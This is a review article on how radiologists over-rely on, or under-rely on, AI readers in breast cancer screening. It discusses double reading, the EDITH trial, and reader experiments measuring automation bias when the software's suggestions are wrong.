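# Over-reliance on AI second readers in screening programmes

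## Double reading and the places where AI enters it

Cancer screening programmes regularly test people who have no symptoms, to find disease while treatment is still likely to work. Breast screening uses mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and in many European programmes two clinicians read each one. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now analyse the same images, and programmes have begun to try it as a replacement for one of the two clinicians or as an aid to both. A clinician who works with such a system may accept an incorrect output and make an error that he or she would have avoided alone, which researchers call over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which a clinician who is wrong rejects the system's correct output.

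### From mammogram to recall

Nearly every screening mammogram comes from a woman without cancer. England's programme found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Under the national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (updated March 2024), each reader should report at least 4,000 screening cases a year. At that rate, 4,000 cases would include about 36 detectable cancers, fewer than one a week.

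When a disease is this rare, even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known illustration in which 1% of women have breast cancer, and mammography flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 women, the test flags eight of the ten with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 7% of the flagged women have cancer. Actual programmes do better. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that 68,664 women in England were referred for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 cancers were found, roughly one for every four women referred.

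Part of the improvement comes from the way programmes organise the reading. A first reader examines the images, compares them with any earlier mammograms the service holds, and records an opinion. A second reader then does the same. English guidance requires both readings but lets each service choose whether the second reader works blind, without knowing the first opinion. Even where the software hides that opinion, the paperwork may disclose it, so one reader could lean on another before AI was involved. The guidance cites a 2015 study by Klompenhouwer and others in which blind reading raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

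If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. In England a third reader or a small panel makes the decision, and some services also arbitrate cases that both readers reported as abnormal, to lower a high recall rate. Swedish practice is similar. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes how any examination flagged by either reader goes to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests or send her an all-clear letter.

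Arbitration can remove false alarms, but it cannot find a cancer in an image that never reaches it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used records from the Karolinska University Hospital to study 379 women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years of the mammogram and 379 who stayed healthy. At the time of screening, one or both readers had flagged 241 of the cancers and 17 of the healthy women. Consensus discussions then dismissed 11 of the 17 false alarms, but also nine of the 241 cancers. A programme can therefore miss a cancer because no reader flags it or because the arbitration panel overrules a reader who was right. Some women whose cancers are missed are later diagnosed with an interval cancer, which is one found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, three years later in England.

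### What the human sees, and when

The least intrusive way of using AI is as an independent reader. The software scores each examination and flags it if the score passes a preset threshold, and this result replaces one of the two human opinions. The human reader does not see the result while reading and so cannot copy it. Deference can still arise indirectly in two ways. A reader who knows that the software will also check the image may search it less thoroughly, a form of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Arbitrators, who settle disagreements between the human and the AI, can also give the software's opinion too much weight if they know which one it is. They can also give it too little, since most of the software's flags they see will be false and they may get used to dismissing them.

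Prompts show radiologists the AI's output while they are still searching the images. In the reader study that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran, the screen showed the highest AI score for each breast below the images, on a scale up to 100, and a coloured mark on any spot that scored 10 or more. The radiologists saw the scores and marks before they made their decisions. Marks can draw a radiologist's attention to a harmless shadow, or lead them to stop searching too early when an image has none. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think this use of AI involves the most interaction between radiologist and software, and they want reader studies done before any clinic adopts it.

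A programme can also have the AI complete the first reading and ask a human to review it. The display may look much the same as with prompts, but the reader starts from a finished verdict and has to confirm or overturn it. A human second reader who can see the first reader's verdict is in the same position. Unless the software requires the reviewer to record an opinion before it shows the verdict, nobody will know what the reviewer would have concluded alone.

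In triage, the AI score determines how many people read an image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that proposed sending only the examinations the AI rates as high-risk to a radiologist. In the study's retrospective data, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Nobody would read the low-risk examinations, so no individual reader would be deferring to the AI; the programme would have decided in advance to accept its negative results. Milder versions keep one human reader for the low-risk images and two for the rest.

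A reader in such a scheme may infer the AI's opinion from the worklist even when no score is shown. The Karolinska sample offers some evidence for this. The study radiologists read it without AI and without knowing that half the women had cancer. Their sensitivity after consensus was 81%, compared with 61% for the original screening readers of the same images, and their specificity was 67%, compared with 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers the list contained and became more willing to flag cases. The comparison is loose, because the study radiologists also lacked the biopsy histories and symptom reports that the original readers had. But if this interpretation is right, a list of low-risk images could make readers more likely to let doubtful cases pass.

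Finally, the AI can act as a safety net, issuing a warning only after human readers have judged an image normal. Yao and Chae introduce a French study of this arrangement. The reader has already recorded an opinion and must decide only whether to revise it. A reader may recall a healthy woman because of a mistaken warning, or dismiss a correct warning. The absence of a warning does not worsen a judgement already made, but a reader who counts on the safety net may have searched less carefully.

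### Defining and measuring reliance

To tell whether a reader relied on the AI too much or too little, we need to know four things about the same image: the reader's initial judgement, the AI's advice, the reader's final judgement, and the correct answer, which in screening comes from biopsy and years of follow-up. Von Felten and colleagues take a scheme of this kind from earlier work by Schemmer and others. They applied it in an online experiment where 46 lay participants sorted fictitious patients into cases of cold, influenza and dengue fever, but it fits decisions about whether to recall a patient equally well.

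Suppose a reader judges 200 test images, sees the AI's advice on each and then judges again. The first judgement and the advice agree on 150 images, and both are right on 140 of these and wrong on 10. The other 50 divide as follows.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Outcome | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance | 6 |
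| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance (incorrect self-reliance) | 18 |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often readers kept their initial decision when it was correct and the AI was wrong. Relative AI-reliance (RAIR) is how often readers switched to the AI's decision when their own was wrong and the AI was correct.

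RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 14 / 20 = 0.7

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance) = 12 / 30 = 0.4

The ideal is 1 on both. A reader who always copied the AI would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who ignored it would have the reverse. The imaginary reader here improves from 160 correct judgements to 166, but always following the AI would have produced 170, with 20 cases of over-reliance instead of six. Sensible trust in an accurate but fallible system will sometimes lead to over-reliance, so a count of those cases means little without the matching count of under-reliance.

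Neither ratio includes the 150 images on which the reader and the AI agreed from the start. Von Felten and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or held the same view already. In the example, the reader's final judgement matches the AI's on 168 images, or 84%, but the reader changed an answer on only 18 of them. Agreement is even less informative in screening, because the reader and the AI both call almost every case normal. Two readers who each independently recalled 4% of women at random would agree on 92% of cases.

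Low prevalence also distorts the ratios. An AI with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, screening 1,000 women of whom nine have cancer, will miss about two cancers and raise about 50 false alarms. A reader could dismiss every false alarm, accept both misses, and still have an RSR above 0.9. Studies therefore have to report the two kinds of AI error separately. Most studies also use samples with far more cancers than a real clinic would see.

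The usual names for the corresponding human errors come from research on automation. An omission error is a failure to notice something because the system gave no alert, such as missing a cancer in an area without a prompt. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a mark. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over available contrary evidence. Automation bias is a proposed cause of over-reliance, which is an outcome that researchers can count. Over-reliance can also have other causes, including fatigue, a reasonable belief that the AI is usually right or, as some researchers suggest, the habit of treating the AI as a teammate rather than a tool.

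Prompts make all such counting difficult because the reader never forms an unaided first judgement. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues dealt with this by having the radiologists read the whole set without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The earlier session only approximates the missing judgement, because people who read the same mammogram twice sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. In a simple before-and-after comparison, some of those changes will be counted as reliance.

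### The EDITH trial

Britain is now testing two of these arrangements in a randomised trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The University of Warwick, the University of Cambridge and Cambridge University Hospitals lead the trial, which has £10 million of government money. Nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years. In November 2026 NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that invitations had gone out and that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. The purpose is to find more cancers and to save labour, since most images might then need only one specialist instead of two.

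The ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a trial planned to include 660,000 women. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three procedures. On control days, two human experts read the images as usual. In one AI arm, a human expert reads first and the AI replaces the second reader, to catch cancers the expert may have missed. In the other, the AI first sorts the images by likelihood of cancer. One expert then reads those with a low likelihood and two read those with a high likelihood, and all of them can see the AI's decision. Images with a very high score go to arbitration whatever the readers think, and humans do all arbitration.

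The important difference between the AI arms, for deference, is whether the expert reads before or after seeing the AI result. An expert who reads before the AI records an opinion that its output cannot have influenced. In the triage arm, the expert reading a low-likelihood image already knows the AI result, and if that expert passes the image, no other human need look at it. The registry entry leaves open whether arbitrators will know which opinion came from the AI. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre starts with a short phase in which two experts read as usual and may also consider the AI result, partly so that they become familiar with the software.

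The trial has two primary outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and compares each AI arm separately with the control. The investigators would regard one additional cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each arm, that means about 220 more cancers and at most 440 more recalls. Both outcomes will combine the accuracy of the software, the effect of having fewer human readers and any deference by those who remain, so they can't be used alone to measure how much the readers relied on the AI. ISRCTN does list reader behaviour among the secondary outcomes, including time on task, batch length and reader experience. Because every centre runs all three arms, the same people may read with AI one day and without it the next, and habits from the AI days could carry over into the control readings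 and shrink the measured difference.

The primary analysis will take place at the end of the four-year trial, before the data on interval cancers are available. A final analysis will include those data once the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

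## What happens to expert readings when the AI is wrong

The main outcomes of a trial such as EDITH cannot isolate how readers respond to the software's errors. To study this, researchers need images on which they know the AI is wrong. Good software makes few mistakes, so they usually invent some. The best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reported how 27 radiologists responded to false suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, joint advice since issued by five radiology societies, cites such an experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers show automation bias.

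### A simulated AI and 27 radiologists

The radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score and an optional heatmap, a coloured overlay marking suspicious areas. The suggestions did not come from a working AI. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The scores came from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks and which guides the next step in a woman's care. Category 1 means a normal image, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding, 4 a suspicious finding and 5 a finding that is very likely to be cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, grouped 1 with 2 as benign and 4 with 5 as malignant, because the two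 groups have different consequences for treatment. Dratsch and colleagues required the exact category, so they counted choosing 2 instead of 1 as an error, though it would probably have changed nothing for the woman. A reader in a screening programme makes a cruder decision, whether to recall the woman.

The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes and the average time spent reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

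| Radiologists | Number | Average mammography experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers and was surprised that they also affected the experts. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the three groups' average experience as 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which presumably counts all their work in radiology. The first two groups were doctors with some years of training who had only recently begun to read mammograms, so only the five very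 experienced radiologists had a background like that of a screening reader. Each of the five saw 12 wrong suggestions, so their 45.5% accuracy on those cases amounts to about 27 correct ratings out of 60.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

The gap between the last two columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI. The columns compare images with a right suggestion to images with a wrong one. A reader who ignored the suggestions would score about the same on both, provided the images were equally hard, so a gap this large shows that the suggestions mattered. With right suggestions, radiologists who had five months' practice did as well as colleagues with almost eleven years, and they probably owed some of that accuracy to the AI. If so, they would have scored below 80% alone, and the wrong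 suggestions lowered their accuracy by less than the full 60 points.

When the AI is wrong, a reader may also give a different wrong rating. The researchers in the trainee simulation used a stricter test, counting automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the AI's error. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that the readers in Dratsch's experiment incorrectly followed the AI in 20 to 45% of cases, but those figures seem to be the share of ratings that were correct despite a wrong suggestion. The share of ratings that copied the AI could have been as high as 80% among the least experienced readers and 55% among the most experienced.

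The same figures also show some under-reliance. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the table's percentages apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. So the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. They accepted many of its errors, but also gave a different reading on about a fifth of the mammograms it got right.

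In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation. He points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of software in clinical use, and that the radiologists' decisions had no clinical consequences. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

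These limits don't all bias the result in the same direction. An error rate of 30% inflates the number of mistakes, but it may not inflate the chance that a reader accepts any one wrong suggestion, because frequent errors give readers more cause for suspicion. Software that is nearly always right might get less scrutiny. The 10 correct suggestions at the start mimic the way a reliable product earns trust in a clinic, though over a much shorter period, and here the trust persisted after the system began making errors. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of 10 and their own skill a median of two, although the system was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. The absence of consequences is the limit most likely to exaggerate the effect, since a radiologist who signs a real report has better reasons to check.

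### Other readers and other errors

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, ran a similar experiment with many more readers in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023). They showed 15 mammograms to 92 radiologists, who rated each breast separately and so made 2,760 decisions. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one BI-RADS category and two by two categories, with equal numbers too high and too low. The researchers left out category 1 because clinicians can treat it as interchangeable with category 2, which removed one source of trivial errors. The radiologists saw a suggestion only if they pressed a button, but their ratings still followed the suggestions, right or wrong. All the groups had the suggestions available, so this experiment also lacks a group that read without AI.

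A later experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, with AI. This time the suggestions came from a real system, but the researchers secretly moved 30% of them by one category, which made the errors plausible. When the radiologists saw a false suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). The rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced readers and 30% for the two most experienced, which works out at 25 and 18 cases out of 60.

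These rates are much lower than the shares of wrong ratings in the Cologne experiment, but they measure only whether the reader adopted the AI's error, so the two sets of results could be more similar than they look. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the Milan researchers included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and half of their mammograms showed cancer. They present the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its frequency.

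Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied the software's own errors outside screening, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. They read the scans with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly normal. With the false marks on the screen, they rated only seven that way and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both times.

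Because each reader judged the same spots with and without AI, Kim and colleagues come closer than Dratsch to measuring over-reliance. The false marks in their study were also real AI errors that something in the image could explain, such as a looping vessel or a small widening where an artery branches. Someone who has seen hundreds of these can identify them. An invented BI-RADS category may give even an expert less in the image to check it against, which could explain why the experts in Cologne were misled more than those in Munich. With only five experts in one study and three in the other, chance could also explain the difference.

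Readers who change their answer after seeing the AI's output may have deferred to it, or they may have looked again and seen something they had missed, which is how a second opinion ought to work. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who had changed a category said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and roughly as many said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason.

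### A changed answer and a changed threshold

Besides causing errors on single images, an AI can change how suspicious an image has to look before a reader flags it. This threshold applies to every image the reader assesses. A reader with a higher threshold will recall fewer healthy women and miss more cancers, whether or not the AI was wrong about any of the images.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found such a shift when their study radiologists read the Karolinska images again with AI. The software, Lunit's Insight MMG, was set to flag examinations scoring 40 or more out of 100, a level chosen earlier to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. At that setting, the AI flagged far fewer images than the radiologists did when reading alone. When the radiologists read with AI, their results fell between the two.

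| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists without AI, after consensus | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI, after consensus | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any consensus | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had found before and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. Small tumours accounted for most of the loss. The radiologists found 119 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm, down from 134, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134. The average time for both readings of an examination, up to the decision whether to flag it, fell from 21 seconds to 13.

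After seeing the AI's output, the first reader (a role shared by two radiologists) withdrew 66 of 321 flags and added two, and the second withdrew 102 of 251 and added four. Nearly all the withdrawn flags (64 of 66 and 97 of 102) were on images the reader had placed in the middle category, similar to BI-RADS 3. Most withdrawals were correct, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's were for women with cancer.

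Subtle signs made a reader more likely to withdraw a flag. The first reader withdrew 29% of flags on images with architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, but only 8% on images with calcifications, which are small bright specks. Most of the abandoned distortions were harmless, so this reader wrongly withdrew only six of the 100 flags for distortion, compared with five of the 100 for calcifications. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues say that mistaken withdrawals were also more common with subtle signs, but their counts hardly support that for this reader.

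How much of the overall change was a shift of threshold? A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough answer. It assumes that each image arouses some degree of suspicion, that cancers arouse more on average, and that the levels for cancers and healthy breasts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reader flags everything above a threshold. The distance between the curves, called d′, measures how well the reader can tell cancers from healthy breasts, wherever the threshold lies:

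d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the radiologists without AI, d′ was 0.88 + 0.45 = 1.33. With AI it was 0.67 + 1.08 = 1.75. If the AI had changed only their threshold, raising specificity to 86% would have cut sensitivity to about 60%, and the radiologists would have found about 226 cancers instead of the 284 they found with AI. On this estimate, the AI made them stricter and also gave them useful information. The estimate is crude because it treats a whole panel as one reader. The session with AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

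The same calculation gives a different result for computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer, but it missed the cancer site in 15 of the 31. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the others, up from 16.9%. All 19 raised their recall rate. Their d′ rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, which means they had become more willing to recall but hardly any better at telling who had cancer.

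Recalls fell with the strict AI and rose with the indiscriminate CAD, as one would expect if readers drift towards the software's rate of flagging. The comparison is suggestive only, because the studies used different readers and images, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tried a single AI setting. Readers copying the AI's verdicts could also explain part of their result, because the radiologists had flagged so many images alone that copying a strict AI would remove far more flags than it added. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many of the 39 lost cancers the AI had also missed, which the researchers do not report.

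Al-Bazzaz and colleagues treat the shift in threshold and the acceptance of individual wrong suggestions as two types of automation bias. They think a programme could use the first, for example to make its readers more uniform or to find more cancers in high-risk groups, but should try to prevent the second. A programme can also detect a shift in threshold from its recall and detection rates and adjust the software's setting. Accepted wrong suggestions are harder to detect from those rates, because a false recall on one image and a missed cancer on another can leave the recall rate unchanged. Dratsch's figures look more like accepted wrong suggestions than a shift in threshold. A reader who had become stricter or more lenient would have changed ratings on all the images, yet accuracy remained around 80% wherever the suggestion was right.

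### What experience protects against

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different readers. If 40 readers each gain two percentage points of sensitivity from a tool and 10 each lose eight, the average change is zero. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warned that common methods of assessment could miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse. They therefore analysed data from an earlier study in which 50 professionals had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without CAD. They estimated CAD's effect on the readers' decisions with stepwise regression, which builds a statistical model by adding or removing one explanatory factor at a time.

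CAD could help weaker readers while harming stronger ones because its effect may depend on how hard a cancer is to detect. In their summary of the research, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe a finding that CAD raised sensitivity for relatively easy cancers and lowered it for harder ones. They add that researchers attributed the loss to readers relying on CAD when they were unsure. A weaker reader misses some easy cancers, which CAD's marks can help them find, and would miss most of the hard ones even without CAD. A stronger reader already finds the easy cancers, so has little to gain, but may dismiss a hard one they would otherwise have caught because CAD did not mark it. CAD could therefore narrow the gap between readers partly by making the best ones worse.

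In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced radiologists' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could have been due to chance. They gained the most from the software and were also the most easily misled by it. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in either measure among the very experienced readers, though their sample was small.

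Experience seems to help most when the AI raises a false alarm. In the Cologne experiment, the experts had the clearest advantage when the AI's suggestion was too high. For these suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. The experts in Munich likewise ignored marks on harmless vessels. Confidence may partly explain this, since Dratsch and colleagues suggest that radiologists who doubt their own ratings are more open to wrong suggestions. But even very experienced radiologists followed some wrong suggestions in both mammography experiments. The most experienced pair in Milan followed three in ten of the false suggestions they saw first.

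There is less sign that experience prevents a change of threshold. The three radiologists in the Karolinska study had each worked in breast imaging for more than five years, two of them for more than ten, and they withdrew between a fifth and two-fifths of their flags. The second reader withdrew the larger share, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that reader was the more experienced, so the difference can't be attributed to experience. Readers also find it hard to correct their own threshold. An expert can look again at a marked spot and decide it is harmless, but can't tell from any single image that they have become stricter over the whole list.

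Experienced readers may be most vulnerable to AI error when the AI misses a cancer and leaves the image unmarked, because they have no mark to check. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% for such cancers when they read alone, and 39% when they read with the AI.

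## Why readers miss cancers that the AI did not mark

A reader can check an AI prompt by looking at one place on the image, but checking for a cancer the AI left unmarked means searching both breasts in every view, which is the whole job of reading a mammogram. If readers check less when checking takes more time and effort, they are likely to correct the AI's false prompts more often than its misses.

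In a Strasbourg experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, along with the marks of a first reader, either human or AI. As second readers, the radiologists could accept marks, delete them or add their own. They dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%), but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it (38%).

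These counts combine human and AI first readers, and a cancer that one reader has missed is probably hard for the next one too. The lower rate could reflect difficult images as well as a less thorough search. Some of the AI's marks are also hard to check. The second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on macrocalcifications, which are coarse specks and usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist can often dismiss a coarse speck at a glance but may need a biopsy to tell a benign mass from a cancer.

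### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

When the same readers read the same cancers with and without AI, the difficulty of the images cannot explain a difference in their results. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with the ten NHS readers whose sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had falsely marked. The other cases were 26 cancers it had marked and six healthy women it had cleared.

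Without AI, the median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed. With AI, the median was between five and six. An experienced reader could therefore see most of these cancers, and the readers missed many of them only when they saw the AI's output.

All ten readers seem to have found fewer of these 14 cancers with AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by AuntMinnie, reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall, which is the probability of a change at least this consistent if the AI had made no difference. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the size rank and direction of each change between the two sessions. With ten readers, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2 in 1,024, or 0.002, and only when all ten change in the same direction. This reading assumes that the test compared readers, as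 the reported medians suggest. The result is strong evidence about these 14 cancers but weaker evidence about others, because a test across readers does not account for chance in the choice of images, and each cancer makes up seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity.

All ten readers viewed the images alone first, then with AI. Practice on the same images should have helped them find more cancers the second time, so it can't easily explain a fall in detection, but boredom or haste could. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Diagnostic Imaging), quotes a passage from the paper in which Taib and colleagues write that the readers' eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. If the readers had lost interest, their eye movements should also have changed on the 26 correctly marked cancers, unless the prompts held their attention there.

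An experiment with the older CAD software avoids the problem of order by using different readers with and without the software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, had 20 readers decide whether to recall each of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. The readers could see the CAD output, which was wrong for half of the cancers. After some unexpected results, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD. On average, the readers without CAD found more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that CAD had failed to prompt correctly. The two groups may have differed in skill, which Taib and colleagues avoided by testing the same people twice. Both experiments found that readers using the software detected fewer of the cancers that it missed.

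Software can miss a cancer but mark another part of the image, as in the CAD cases that Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) describe in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*. A reader who correctly dismisses that mark may feel that they have dealt with the image, although they have learned nothing about the rest of the breast. Taib and colleagues describe their missed cancers as cases where the AI failed to highlight the correct area, which includes images with misplaced prompts and images with no prompts.

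The selection of cases makes the Nottingham experiment a limited guide to how often readers miss unmarked cancers in practice. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases and missed 35% of the cancers, far more than a clinic would accept. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, so they may have trusted it more than people who had seen it fail, or less than people who had seen it succeed for years.

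### Whether low scores reassured the readers

The median reader cleared three of the 14 healthy women with false prompts when reading alone and between five and six with AI, a rise in median specificity from 21% to 39%. Hall takes this to mean that radiologists are reasonably well calibrated in their scepticism about prompts. But even with AI, the readers recalled about three in five of these women, which reflects poorly on their judgement. Scepticism also does not explain the improvement. A reader who rightly ignores a false prompt should reach the same verdict as they would have reached alone. These readers did better, so something must have made them drop suspicions they had held in the first session.

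The displayed scores may have made readers less likely to recall women. AuntMinnie reproduces the mammogram of one healthy woman on which the software placed three prompts, two with a score of 35 on the left breast and one with a score of 10 on the right. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without AI, and two did with AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* gives the developer's recommended threshold for recall as 10, so all three prompts met it. But readers may take a score of 35 on a scale that runs to 100 to mean that cancer is unlikely. The Karolinska researchers set the same product's threshold at 40, which would have classed this woman's examination as clear.

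If the readers understood the numbers that way, they were following the AI on the healthy women just as they did on the missed cancers, and specificity was higher because they deferred to the AI when it was right. Jessie Gommers, who led a Dutch eye-tracking study with different software, similarly told DOTmed that radiologists seemed to adjust their reading to the AI's level of suspicion. The article adds that low scores appeared to reassure them.

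Another possibility is that the readers raised their threshold for all women, as in the Karolinska study, since they recalled fewer women in both groups. The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much this could explain. Without the software, the readers flagged 71% of the missed cancers and 79% of the healthy women with false prompts. Their d′ on these 28 cases was therefore slightly negative (0.55 − 0.81 = −0.26), because the researchers had picked cancers that the software missed and healthy breasts that it marked as suspicious. If the readers had only raised their threshold until specificity reached 39%, they would still have found about half of the cancers, but they found 39% of them. On this estimate, a stricter threshold could explain about 20 of the 32 percentage points they lost, and the rest would need a cause specific to cancers without a correct prompt. The split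 is very approximate because it relies on medians from so few cases.

Practice could also have raised specificity, since the readers had seen the images before. Comparing the false prompts by score would help to separate the explanations. If low scores reassured the readers, recalls should have fallen mainly where the score was low, and held steady or risen where it was 80 or 90. A stricter threshold or more practice should have reduced recalls at every score. The mammogram with scores of 10 and 35 fits the first prediction, but researchers choose illustrations that show the effect clearly.

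The answer affects how a manufacturer should set the software. Taib and colleagues want thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts. They add that the number of prompts should not grow, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would mark some of the cancers that now go unmarked, but with very low scores. If a low score reassures readers, they might be no more likely to catch a cancer marked 7 out of 100 than an unmarked one.

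### Searching less or deciding differently

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. The argument from verification cost predicts the first kind of miss. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and interpreted the results as reduced search effort. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this difference for the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract reports it for the healthy women with false prompts.

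These changes are small compared with the loss of sensitivity. Over 25 seconds, the median time for an image without prompts, the readers would have made about 11 fixations instead of 12. One missing fixation can hardly explain four or five more missed cancers out of 14, unless it was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. A count of fixations cannot show whether it was, because it does not include where the readers looked.

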